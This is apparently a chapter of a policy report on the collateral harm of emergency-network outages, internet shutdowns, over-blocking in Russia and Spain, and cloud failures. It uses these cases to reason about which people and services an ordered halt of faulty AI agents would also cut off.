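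An Australian phone that can't connect to its own network is supposed to place emergency calls through a competitor's, which engineers call camping on. Many phones failed to do so that day, and the Schott review left the reason unresolved, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society. A likely reason is that the phones still had an Optus signal good enough for ordinary calls, so nothing triggered the switch. If so, these callers would have been safer if the Optus network had gone down completely.

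It was hard to establish how many people died as a result of the outage. Early reports linked four deaths to it. The news site Region listed three, two in South Australia and one in Western Australia, and described the death of an infant as probably unrelated. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that the number had been reduced to two by December, after advice from the police. Two deaths among 455 failed calls is about one in 230, which is not a reliable death rate because two is too small a number, some callers may have got through on another phone, and a link between a failed call and a death does not establish that an ambulance would have come in time.

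Unlike the researchers in Tigray, the Australian authorities had a list of failed calls. The phone company has to try to contact each caller, and if it can't confirm that the person is safe, police may go to the address. Yet the federal department that oversees Triple Zero normally gets no information on what happened to a caller's health, because privacy rules keep it with state authorities. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) also covers a separate failure on 24 September 2025, involving a Samsung phone with outdated software on another company's network. Either the caller or someone in the caller's household died, but the department could not establish who had made the calls, or whether they came before or after the death.

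That failed call led investigators to a fault in a range of older Samsung phones. About 49,000 of them cannot be fixed with new software, and Australian rules require phone companies to cut such phones off. The companies had already blocked around 276,000 phones in October 2024, when the old 3G networks closed. The rules are meant to ensure that every connected phone can reach an ambulance, but the owner of a blocked phone loses ordinary calls too. The cutoff is fairly careful, as owners are notified beforehand and the Samsung owners get offers such as discounted replacements.

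The inquiries have since turned to penalties and redesign. In July 2026 the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), took Optus's mobile subsidiary to the Federal Court. ACMA (2026) alleges breaches on 1,005 occasions, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000, or about A$251 million in total. The court has not yet ruled. The Senate committee delivered its final report on 21 September 2026, ten days after another Optus fault disrupted some emergency calls for 76 minutes. The committee examined eight failures since 2018 and made 11 recommendations, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*.

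The senators want a public body to take over Telstra's role and a review of the "fragmented" process for checking on callers. They also want phones to be able to roam onto a competitor's network for all purposes during an outage. Telstra opposes this because its network could be overloaded when a competitor's fails. This objection is serious because a network sized for ordinary demand may fail when everyone turns to it, and ordinary calls could then compete with emergency calls for capacity.

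### Shutdowns without an end date

The Optus outage shows that deaths can follow even a few hours without emergency calls. Other kinds of harm take longer to appear. Someone halfway through tuberculosis treatment is in trouble when the pills run out, and a nurse can work without pay for a while but may have to leave after some months. When the authorities disrupted the internet in Anglophone Cameroon in 2017, most of the young technologists building careers there had to move abroad, Felicia Anthonio of Access Now told TechRadar. They would not all have returned as soon as the connection was restored. Estimates that assume the same cost for each day of a shutdown miss such losses.

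Rosson and Anthonio (2026) report in *Deliberately forgotten* that open-ended shutdowns are increasing every year, and attribute this to authorities that want to keep entire populations permanently disconnected. They draw on anonymous testimony collected between 2024 and 2026 from Myanmar, Sudan, Gaza and Annobón, an island in Equatorial Guinea, among other places. People described trouble reaching relatives, finding information and earning a living, according to CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions*. The accounts come through an organisation that campaigns against shutdowns, and outsiders can't check most of them because the witnesses need protection. They are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur, but not of how common each one is.

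The end of such a shutdown can be as unclear as its planned length. Access Now argues that people may still lack a usable connection after officials announce that service is back. Fighting may have damaged masts and cables, and the authorities may restore service only in some districts, at some hours or at low speed. In Tigray, after more than two years of disruption during the war, renewed restrictions have raised fears of further isolation. Measuring harm only up to the official end date therefore tends to underestimate it.

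Not knowing the end date probably does harm too. If a hospital knows its phones will be back on Friday, it can print its patient lists, stock up on drugs and tell its specialists where to be. Without a date, it must choose between improvising day by day and building a permanent substitute it may not need. People don't face that choice in exam shutdowns because the hours are fixed.

### Which of these harms a halt of AI agents could repeat

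The callers, nurses and patients in these cases did not depend on AI agents, so their experience can't tell us what happens when an agent doing such work stops. A halt at a model provider would leave phones, banks and roads working. It could cut people off from an ambulance, a drug delivery or a specialist only if an agent had taken over a step in providing that help and nobody was ready to do it by hand. Where no hospital or emergency service has handed over such a step, estimates of the halt's harm should exclude the deaths in Australia and the missed treatment in Tigray.

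A blanket halt at a payment rail, by contrast, can stop wages whether or not any agent is involved. The staff at Ayder went without wages for nine months. A halt of a few hours would do far less harm, but it could still hurt someone who had no cash and was due to be paid that day.

The Optus failure shows why anyone planning a halt needs to plan for interrupted tasks. The company downstream saw nothing wrong because calls that never reached it produced no error messages. Like Optus, an operator that stopped its agents would have the only record of what failed to go through. It would need to keep that record, contact the customers whose tasks were interrupted and pass urgent tasks to someone who can act. Australia's phone companies have to do this for emergency calls, but it still took months to settle on a number of deaths after the Optus failure.

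## How blocking one service cuts off others on shared infrastructure

The Optus failure affected Optus customers and the people who needed help from them. A deliberate block can do damage much further from its target, because a filter identifies a service only by an address, a name or a pattern in the traffic. Unrelated services may share that identifier and be blocked too, which is called over-blocking.

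### Many names behind one address

Websites with different names often share a numerical address. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other firms' websites, puts many customers behind the same address. The visitor's browser sends the site's name with its request, and Cloudflare's machine uses the name to return the right site. A filter that blocks the address blocks every site that shares it.

Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) counted 255 million domain names on about 16 million IP addresses. Fewer than ten addresses led to a fifth of the names, while 43.7% of the addresses had only one of the names. Blocking an address may therefore affect no other sites or millions of them, and the blocker has no complete list of those sites to check beforehand.

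In August 2022, an Austrian court ordered internet providers to block 11 of Cloudflare's IP addresses to stop 14 websites accused of copyright infringement. Thousands of other sites became unreachable for two days. Cloudflare, which cites the case, has a commercial interest in opposing such blocks, but the example is hard to dismiss.

A cloud customer can also give up an IP address and rent another within minutes, so a block on the old address affects whoever gets it next. Filtering by domain name avoids both problems, but a badly written rule can block the wrong domains.

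### The attempt to ban Telegram, 2018–2020

In July 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, demanded that the messaging app Telegram hand over the keys to decrypt messages. The company replied that it could not, because users' devices generate the keys for secret chats. On 13 April 2018 a Moscow court allowed the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, to block the app.

The blocking began on 16 April with Telegram's own addresses. Telegram had built its app to switch to new addresses if blocked, and it moved to servers rented from Amazon. Roskomnadzor responded by blocking more than 800,000 Amazon addresses by that evening, according to Meduza's *Russia's state censor blocks hundreds of thousands of IP addresses* (2018). It then added a range of Google addresses, 35.192.0.0/12, as a single entry. These addresses are 32 binary digits long, and "/12" covers every address with the same first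 12 digits. The other 20 digits can vary, so the one entry blocked 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, addresses.

By 20 April, Russia had blocked 18.858 million IP addresses, Juri (2018) told fellow network operators in *Russian government blocked 18mln IPs at 20/04/2018*. The blocked addresses now included ranges belonging to Microsoft, DigitalOcean, OVH and Hetzner. The Moscow Times' *Twitter, Facebook Blacklisted in Russia's Telegram Ban* reports that the list also contained addresses of Facebook, Twitter and the Russian companies Yandex and VKontakte for two hours one Friday.

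Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018) describes a weekend in Moscow during the Telegram ban when Amazon's shop, Google Search and an airline's check-in page failed. *The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021) reports more than 46,000 complaints to the hotline of the regulator, Roskomnadzor. An estate agency estimated that it lost about five million roubles in ten days without its website, and 150 organisations filed complaints over collateral damage. Roskomnadzor admitted to disrupting 400 websites, according to Meduza's *Russia's federal censor unblocks several million Google IP addresses* (2018).

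Telegram itself was back online within a few hours, according to The Star's *Russia lifts ineffective ban on Telegram messaging app* (2020). Some small internet providers never enforced the ban, and government agencies kept posting on their own Telegram channels. Telegram's statistics show that its Russian audience doubled after 2018. In June 2020 Roskomnadzor dropped the ban, citing founder Pavel Durov's "stated readiness to counter terrorism and extremism", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia ‘Unblocks’ Telegram Messenger in Surprise Reversal* (2020).

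Roskomnadzor unblocked 3.7 million Google addresses in May 2018, but it kept 2.7 million Amazon addresses blocked until January 2019. TASS's *Russian media watchdog unblocks 2.7 mln IP addresses belonging to Amazon* reports that its experts had by then found that Telegram had left the Amazon addresses "a long time ago". The heating manufacturer Ariston had blamed the April blocks for faults in the app its customers use to control their boilers remotely.

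Outsiders could also influence what the system blocked. In May 2018 the engineer Leonid Evdokimov used a script to make a public graph of the number of blocked addresses spell "Digital Resistance" in Morse code. Roskomnadzor then cleared expired domain names from its blacklist, and the number of blocked addresses fell from 15 million to 11 million. Evdokimov wanted to expose the flaw, but someone malicious could have used the same kind of weakness to get a competitor blocked.

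Roskomnadzor's deputy head blamed the hosting companies, arguing that Amazon and Google knew exactly which addresses Telegram was using and could have isolated them. He had a point, since a host knows which customer rents which server, while a regulator filtering traffic from outside has to guess. But even if a host cooperates, the banned service may move to other servers. Zello, a walkie-talkie app also banned in Russia, did so after Amazon asked it in early April 2018 to stop using Amazon's servers to get around the ban.

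### Measuring a block's precision and reach

Two fractions describe how well a block works:

precision = blocked items that were meant to be blocked ÷ all blocked items

reach = target items actually blocked ÷ all target items

Evdokimov found that Telegram was using only 18 of about three million blocked Amazon addresses. Precision was therefore about 0.0006%, with roughly 167,000 other addresses blocked for each one that Telegram used. Reach is most naturally measured in users. The Moscow Times' *Telegram Retains Users After Russia’s Ban Amid Internet Chaos* (2018) reports that Telegram had 15 million users in Russia and showed no sign of losing them. If almost none of them lost the service for more than a few hours, reach was close to zero.

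A wider block usually stops more of the targeted service but also disrupts more unrelated ones. Each address range Roskomnadzor added disrupted more unrelated services but did almost nothing more to stop Telegram, which could rent new addresses faster than the regulator could find them.

Precision depends heavily on what one counts. Many of the three million addresses may have served nobody in Russia, so the 0.0006% figure may exaggerate the harm to Russians. In June 2017, a year before Russia tried to block Telegram, a Slovak non-profit called the European Information Society Institute counted blocked websites instead. It found 6.5 million blocked internet resources, 97% of them blocked only as a side effect, which is a precision of about 3%.

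### Four characters too few: Twitter in March 2021

The Telegram failure pushed Russia towards central control, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. A 2019 law on the "sovereign internet" was the first big step. It let Roskomnadzor directly control filtering boxes inside internet providers' networks, instead of sending each provider a list to enforce. On 10 March 2021, Roskomnadzor used these boxes to slow down Twitter, which had not removed content the authorities considered illegal.

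The boxes read the site name that a browser sends unencrypted at the start of a secure connection. One rule targeted t.co, the domain Twitter uses to shorten links, but it matched any name containing those four characters. Every name ending in t.com contains them, so the rule also slowed microsoft.com, reddit.com and rt.com, the Russian state broadcaster's site. Roskomnadzor took more than 24 hours to correct the rule.

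Several Russian government sites failed on the same day. Techdirt's *Russia Slows Down Access to Twitter as New Form of Censorship* (2022) attributes these failures, including that of the regulator's own site, to the t.co rule too. But the regulator's address, rkn.gov.ru, doesn't contain "t.co", so the rule alone can't explain why its site failed. The telecom company Rostelecom blamed a fault in one of its data centres, but Access Now reported that Russian civil society distrusted this explanation.

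In *Throttling Twitter*, Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the slowdown operated. They recorded the download of a 383-kilobyte image from a Twitter server over an unaffected Russian line, then replayed the recording between eight Russian lines and a server at their own university. The replayed traffic did not pass through Twitter's servers, so if it was slow, something along the route must have been reacting to its content. As a control, they replayed the recording with every bit inverted, which removed any readable name.

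Seven of the eight lines slowed the original recording to between 130 and 150 kilobits a second. At that speed the image takes 20 to 24 seconds to load. The team scrambled parts of the opening message and found that the site name triggered the slowdown. The boxes then discarded any data above the limit. A public test website also collected 34,016 measurements of large slowdowns from 401 Russian networks. People who suspect a problem are more likely to run such a test, so these measurements are better evidence of how widely the slowdown spread than of what share of users it affected.

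Roskomnadzor claimed that the slowdown covered all mobile services and half of landline services. Xue and colleagues found it on all four of their mobile lines and three of their four landlines, a reach of 87.5% in a very small sample. When they tested the 100,000 most popular site names after the correction, the boxes slowed only t.co and twitter.com, so precision within that list was 100%. The team began measuring after the correction, and there is no comparable figure for the first day.

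The regulator, Roskomnadzor, said it was slowing only pictures, audio and video, but even the corrected rule affected a domain that delivers program code Twitter needs to run.

Twitter removed 91% of the disputed content, and Roskomnadzor lifted the slowdown on landlines in May. The regulator had also fined Twitter 8.9 million roubles and threatened a complete block, so the slowdown may not have been the only reason Twitter complied. Still, the central filter achieved what blocking millions of addresses had not, with far less lasting damage to bystanders.

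### Russia's limits on whole hosting companies

Russia's blocks were still broad despite better tools. *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet* (Tremante and Starzak) reports that since 9 June 2025, Russian internet providers have cut off downloads from sites behind Cloudflare after about 16 kilobytes. The limit applies separately to each file a page needs. A short text may load in full, but the Twitter image from the earlier experiment would stop loading after about 4%. Mediazona's *The 16‑kilobyte curtain, confirmed. Cloudflare accuses Russia of throttling its traffic* (2025) says the limit covers both older and newer web protocols.

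Tremante and Starzak, writing for Cloudflare, say that Russian officials never explained the measure to the company. They suspect the aim is to replace Western technology with Russian services, and cite outside reports of similar disruption at Hetzner, DigitalOcean and OVH. If they are right, the hosting companies are the target, and the measure would hit them precisely. But a shop whose only connection to the dispute is that it uses Cloudflare is affected just as it would be by over-blocking.

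Russia moved against Telegram again in August 2025, when the authorities announced that they were blocking calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, officially to stop scams and the recruitment of saboteurs. Roskomnadzor later confirmed "gradual restrictions" on Telegram, according to the rights-group statement *Russia: Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day*. The Moscow Times' *By Blocking Telegram, the Kremlin Is Shooting Itself in the Foot* (2026) reports that the app has not worked without a VPN since the start of April 2026. The block clearly reaches much further than the one in 2018, although VPN users still escape it.

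A block that hits only its target can still do a lot of collateral damage when many people depend on the target. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists ordinary Russians, businesses and the armed forces among those inconvenienced by the loss of Telegram. Precision doesn't measure this harm, because a military unit's group chat on Telegram counts as part of the target. The whitelists Russia uses during mobile shutdowns go further and block everything that hasn't been approved.

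### Football piracy in Spain

Courts and private companies can also cause over-blocking, as happened in Spain. In December 2024 a Barcelona court told internet providers to block addresses linked to illegal streams of LaLiga, the top football league. Xataka On's *Spanish soccer league ordered ISPs to block access to Cloudflare* reports that from 2 February 2025, users of two providers, Movistar and O2, noticed unrelated sites failing during matches, but official confirmation took more than a week.

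OONI is a non-profit whose volunteers run an app that tests connections. Its report *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measured the effect from January to June 2026. OONI counted an IP address as blocked if, in a given hour, more than 90% of connection attempts from a Spanish network failed while fewer than 1% failed from Frankfurt. It then looked up which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

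Blocks affected 554,507 of those domains, or about 6%, at some point during the matches. The number of blocked addresses was a very poor measure of the damage. In many single hours, OONI saw only 4 to 20 blocked addresses but more than 400,000 affected domains. One address belonging to the website builder Squarespace accounted for 18,592 affected domains, while 4,286 Amazon addresses accounted for only 11,647.

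OONI doesn't report how many of the affected domains were pirate sites, but even 5,000 would be less than 1% of the total. The others included the sites of the Australian Senate, several branches of Amnesty International and Australia's register for people who want to exclude themselves from gambling. Few people in Spain would need some of these sites on a Saturday night, so the domain count overstates the harm to Spanish users. Failed payments are more serious, and TechRadar's *Cloudflare wants to fix Spain’s blocking of illegal football streams* lists payment platforms among the blocked services.

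LaLiga says that piracy costs Spanish clubs €600 million to €700 million a year. It also complains that Cloudflare obstructs its efforts against piracy, according to Mathrubhumi's *La Liga and Cloudflare clash over online football piracy and internet blocking*. Roskomnadzor made a similar complaint about Amazon and Google. OONI summarises a 2023 discussion paper from the EU's intellectual property office, which says that blocking IP addresses may be the only practical option when a host won't cooperate, but recommends leaving out shared addresses and blocking only during the event. Most Spanish providers seem to follow the advice on timing, but the blocks on Cloudflare include shared addresses.

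OONI didn't measure how many pirate streams the blocks stopped. LaLiga and its broadcasting partner Telefónica reportedly won orders in February 2026 requiring two VPN companies to block 16 streaming sites as well, which suggests that viewers were getting around the blocks. The match-day blocks have continued into the 2026/27 season, according to *First, You Got To Get Mad*, a post on the personal blog Coinerella. In 2020, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over a site that was blocked only because it shared an IP address with a banned one.

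### What a faulty agent shares with ordinary users

Anyone halting a faulty AI agent also has to pick something to block, and most of the candidates can belong to other users too.

| Identifier | Who else may depend on it | How the agent might get around the block |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Other programs and staff behind the same office or cloud gateway | Its program restarts on another server |
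| Account at a shop | The employee whose login the agent uses | It uses a colleague's login |
| Access key for an AI model | All customers of the software firm that holds the key | The program switches to a backup provider |
| Payment token (a number that stands in for a card) | Nobody, if each agent has its own | The owner has registered a second card |
| The agent's declared name | Agents with similar names | The program sends a different name |

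Suppose a software firm runs a purchasing agent for each of 2,000 factories, all through a single key at a model provider. A bad update makes 40 of them order far too many parts. Ten more faulty agents run through a different provider. Blocking the key stops all 2,000 agents, of which 40 are faulty, so precision is 2%. It stops 40 of the 50 faulty agents, so reach is 80%. If the firm instead cancels the payment tokens of the 30 agents whose bad orders it has found, precision rises to 100% but reach falls to 60%.

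Once someone had identified the 40, a separate key for each factory would let the provider stop them without affecting the other 1,960, but it wouldn't stop the ten elsewhere. An agent with a simple fault probably won't move to new addresses as Telegram did, so it should be easier to block, unless its program switches providers automatically.

Names are the riskiest identifier to filter on. A rule that blocks any name containing "buyer-1" also stops buyer-10 to buyer-19, the same error as with t.co. Blocking an agent's shop account can also cut off a person. If the agent that orders a conveyor bearing uses the maintenance manager's login, the manager can't order the part by hand either.

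## How a cloud failure spreads to services that do not know they depend on it

A filter harms bystanders that share an address or a name with its target. A cloud failure can even stop a company that has its own address and machines, if that company relies on something the cloud was doing. Its engineers may not discover this dependence until the failure.

### Regions, zones and the two planes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud hold nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud market, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* (2025). The three providers divide their machines into regions, such as London or northern Virginia, and most regions into availability zones. A zone is one or more connected data centres designed to operate independently of the region's other zones, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud outage at North Virginia data center largely resolved*.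 If a shop runs copies of its site in two zones, the site should stay online when either zone fails.

Cloud engineers also separate the control plane, which starts and changes things, such as renting a new server or changing a password, from the data plane, which serves requests, such as delivering a web page. If only the control plane fails, servers already running can carry on. A guide on AWS re:Post, Amazon's help site for customers, recommends "static stability", which means building a system to keep working without any changes while something it depends on is down.

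A firm that follows that advice and runs its systems in Frankfurt can still depend on Virginia. AWS's *Global services* describes a small set of services with data planes spread around the world but, in most cases, a control plane in a single region. For IAM, the service that decides who may log in and what they may do, that region is us-east-1, in northern Virginia. Creating a storage folder in any region also requires us-east-1, because AWS checks there that nobody else has taken the name. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* warns that a customer who redirects traffic away from us-east-1 through Amazon's usual interface needs us-east-1 to do it.

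Dependence is harder to see when it comes through a supplier. A bank that rents nothing from Google may still buy fraud checks from a firm that rents from Google. In ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, Scott Dawson of the payments company DECTA asks how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

### How Amazon lost an address in October 2025

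The best-documented example began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, in Amazon's us-east-1 region. DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use, lost the address record that tells other computers where to find it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the loss to a collision between automated updates.

A program called the Planner regularly writes a list of the machines that should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run in different zones and publish new lists. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the published one, but while it worked, a second Enactor published a much newer list. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one. The second Enactor had meanwhile started its routine clean-up of outdated lists, and it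 deleted the old list that was now in use.

This meant the database's address no longer led to any machines. It also stopped every Enactor from publishing a correction, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Amazon runs several Enactors so that updates continue if one fails, but the fault could occur only because two were working at once.

Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the record by 2:25 a.m. The database was fully back at 2:40, less than three hours after it failed. The wider outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m., because other systems had broken in the meantime.

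Amazon's server-management system needs DynamoDB to check on each physical machine every few minutes. A machine that misses its checks loses its lease, a temporary registration, and the system doesn't start new customer servers on it. Servers already running were unaffected. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired before it could finish, and the failed attempts rejoined the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again.

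New servers could now start, but many had no network connection because their settings were stuck in a backlog. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, use automatic health checks, and these failed on servers still waiting for their settings. The system therefore removed working servers from service, put them back when the next check succeeded, and removed them again. Engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, waited until 4:05 the next morning for service to be restored.

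The failure also spread beyond Virginia, according to Amazon's account. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region were unable to run queries with an ordinary Amazon login, because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in us-east-1. Some customers also couldn't sign in to the management console in other regions. The support centre switched to another region as planned, but it then locked out legitimate customers because a system that supplies account details sent it invalid responses. Amazon had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for invalid responses.

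International Business Times Australia's *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* reports that the outage affected more than 1,000 companies, including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat. It partly blames databases that keep copies in several regions. Amazon's account is more favourable to that design because customers could still use the copies in other regions, although these fell out of sync with the copy in Virginia.

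### Failures that regions cannot contain

Using several regions helps only if the fault stays in one of them. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare sent a faulty file to machines throughout its network. The file lists the signals a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a program (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions caused duplicate entries, which pushed the file over a limit of 200 signals, and the software that handles web traffic crashed when it read the file. Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes to respond quickly to new kinds of bots, which is also why the fault spread so fast.

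Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Until then, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether visitors are human, which had also failed. Websites on an older version of the software stayed up, but every visitor received a score of zero, which indicates a bot. Sites that block visitors with low scores would have blocked real people too.

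In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers, including some in hospitals, banks and airports. The software ran on customers' own machines, so a second cloud region would not have prevented the crashes. International Business Times Australia puts the damage at $5 billion to $10 billion but cites no source.

### Cloud outages in 2026

Cloud services have continued to fail in 2026, sometimes because of physical damage. On 1 March, during Iranian attacks on the Gulf states, objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. By the next morning a second of the region's three zones had lost power, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). A customer with copies in those two zones could have lost both. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*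 (2026) reports that Amazon later confirmed direct drone hits on two of its facilities in the UAE and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a nearby strike.

Brief electrical faults can also cause long outages. Google Cloud (2026) traces a July outage in the Netherlands, which lasted 14 hours 55 minutes, to a three-millisecond voltage drop that led to a cooling failure. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports a 22-hour Azure outage on the American west coast in May after lightning disturbed the cooling.

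On 20 October, an underground cable fault cut power to one of Google's three zones in London. A second power line was disconnected for repairs but still live on the utility's side, so the control equipment detected power and didn't start the generators. The batteries lasted only minutes. Programs then moved to the other two zones and overloaded them (Google Cloud, 2026). Apigee, a Google service that connects companies' software, should have survived because it is meant to keep three copies of its data, one in each zone, but a scheduling mistake had put two of them in the zone that lost power. Customers had no obvious way to see this, and Apigee returned errors for more than seven hours.

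The outage disrupted Revolut's card payments and transfers across Europe, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Microsoft's email service then failed on 12 and 13 November, affecting users in 74 countries and territories. CityNews attributes the email failure to a hidden Windows defect, a surge of redirected traffic and equipment that was offline.

The case closest to an ordered halt happened in May, when an automated action at Google wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' programs. Railway uses its own machines as well as Amazon's and Google's. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), its own machines and Amazon's kept running, but the equipment that directed visitors to them fetched its list of routes from a system at Google. When the equipment's temporary copy of that list expired, every program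 Railway hosted became unreachable.

Google restored access to Railway's account within about 20 minutes of the first failures, but the outage lasted around eight hours because the disks, servers and network had to recover separately. Once they recovered, Railway sent so many requests to the code-hosting site GitHub that GitHub limited them, which blocked some logins again. TechRadar reported that the suspension was part of a wider sweep that also affected other Google customers. Spreading a system over several zones or regions does not protect it when the provider suspends the whole account (InfoQ, 2026).

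The table lists some of the services that failed and what each depended on. The entry for the UAE bank draws on Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*.

| What failed | What it needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls to firms using Amazon's call-centre service, October 2025 | Load balancers and a service that runs small programs, both in Virginia | AWS |
| Logins to Cloudflare's customer dashboard, November 2025 | Turnstile, which runs on Cloudflare's own network | Cloudflare |
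| A UAE bank's mobile app and contact centre, March 2026 | Apparently Amazon's UAE data centres; exact link not published | Tech Newsday |
| Programs on Amazon's and Railway's machines, May 2026 | A list of routes kept at Google | Khanduri and De Arkland |
| Video hearings in courts in England and Wales, October 2026 | Google's London region; exact link not published | ITPro |
| Email in the National Health Service, with a warning of late prescriptions, November 2026 | Microsoft's email service | Financial Express |

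The evidence for precise links comes from companies' post-mortems. For banks and courts, the public evidence is mostly that their services went down at the same time as the cloud, so it is hard to tell whether they used the cloud directly or through a supplier.

AI services can also fail because of ordinary components. Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot went down in November along with the email service. In June, an overloaded database that held records about deployed tools made Google's Gemini unavailable for about seven hours, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). Such failures increasingly affect other businesses. Barua's *H1 2026 Cloud and SaaS Reliability Report* (2026) lists education technology, customer support and communication tools among the fields that AI model outages disrupted in the first half of the year.

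### Counting what fails together

A list of direct suppliers does not show everything a service depends on. Suppose a database in Virginia supports a login service and a fraud checker. The packaging plant's purchasing agent runs in Frankfurt and needs the login service, plus an AI model in another cloud. The distributor's web shop runs in a third cloud and needs the fraud checker. Only two of these six services use the database directly, but the purchasing agent and the web shop also depend on it.

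If the database fails, it takes down the login service and the fraud checker, and then the agent and the shop. Five of the six stop working, and the maintenance manager can't order a bearing by hand either. If the AI model fails instead, only the model and the agent stop, and the manager can still use the shop.

The number of services that fail also depends on backup arrangements and on how long the failure lasts. If the shop accepts small orders without a fraud check, the database failure takes down four services instead of five. If the agent's login remains valid for an hour, a 30-minute failure won't stop it. A dependency map that leaves out these details can overestimate the damage from a short halt and still be right about a long one.

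AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015) dates an earlier DynamoDB failure to 20 September 2015. InformationWeek's *Amazon Disruption Produces Cloud Outage Spiral* reports that it affected 35 of the 117 services that Amazon then listed, or 30%. Ten of the 35 carried a warning of a possible outage, 13 a warning of persistent slowness, and 12 were only slowed or briefly delayed. The count excludes customers who had built on Amazon's services.

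Within one company, researchers can trace the links directly. In *The Dependency Black Hole*, Zabardast, Paudel and Gonzalez-Huerta (2026) studied a product made of 267 small services. They looked at which services the code refers to, which ones call each other while running, and which ones developers have to change for the same task. The links clustered around a small, dense core, and services further out became increasingly entangled with it. This is a single case study, but Amazon's reliance on DynamoDB fits the pattern.

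Across companies, researchers can mostly measure only who hosts what. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) does this for servers that give AI agents access to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each host's percentage share. The index is 10,000 if one host has everything and 1,000 if ten hosts have equal shares. Requiring a login makes a server more secure but hides part of what the researchers wanted to examine. An index of hosts would also miss a case like Railway, whose programs ran on three companies' machines but depended on one of those companies to be reachable.

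*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that when many firms in a sector build on the same few AI models, no single firm can see the shared risk or remove it with its own controls. Regulators have begun to oversee some cloud companies directly, partly because individual firms cannot manage this kind of risk themselves.

Insurers have a strong interest in these measurements because, as *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) explains, one cloud failure can hit many of their customers at once. Financial Express reports that Morningstar DBRS, a credit-rating agency, estimated insured losses from Microsoft's November outage at $300 million to $500 million. The estimate excludes losses at firms without suitable cover and any other losses that policies don't pay for.

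The usual range for losses from the Amazon outage, $38 million to $581 million, is even less reliable. International Business Times Australia presents it as direct losses from that one event, then gives roughly $581 million as the combined loss from failures at Amazon, Azure and Cloudflare. TechRadar's *Not prepared for cloud outages?* (2026) repeats the range as "material damages". Neither article identifies the original estimate, so what the range includes is unclear.

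### What an ordered halt of a region would take down

Operators have deliberately switched off parts of clouds to protect the machines. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* reports that Google's engineers powered down part of the London region during the heatwave of July 2022. The last affected servers came back after 35 hours and 15 minutes, according to Google Cloud. A deliberate halt of a few hours could therefore disrupt some customers for a day or more.

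A halt can also go further than its operator intends. In February 2017, an Amazon employee trying to remove a few servers from a storage subsystem mistyped a command and removed a larger set, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. This risk is likely to be higher when the staff carrying out a halt are in a hurry and have never practised it.

Suppose an authority ordered all of us-east-1 to stop because faulty agents were running there. Everything hosted only in that region would go down, whether or not it used AI. Programs in other regions could mostly continue, but their owners would lose the parts of the login service that change permissions, including the password and access-role functions listed in AWS's *Appendix A*. A firm in Frankfurt might then be unable to stop its own faulty agent by withdrawing the agent's access.

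The halt might also miss the agents it was meant to stop. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) notes that applications built to run across zones and regions can keep working through an outage. A hospital that has paid for a second region could stay online, but a purchasing agent with the same design would also keep ordering parts. The services with the least redundancy, such as a small charity's website with no backup, would go down regardless of who was at fault.

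A cloud company could stop only the AI chips in a region and leave the ordinary servers running. This would spare most shops and databases, but it would still stop AI that has nothing to do with agents, such as speech recognition for a phone line, if that ran on the same chips. The wording of the order would also matter, because an order to stop "all AI" could be read to include Cloudflare's bot detector, which is a machine-learning model. As the November 2025 failure showed, websites can go down if the software around such a model can't run without it.

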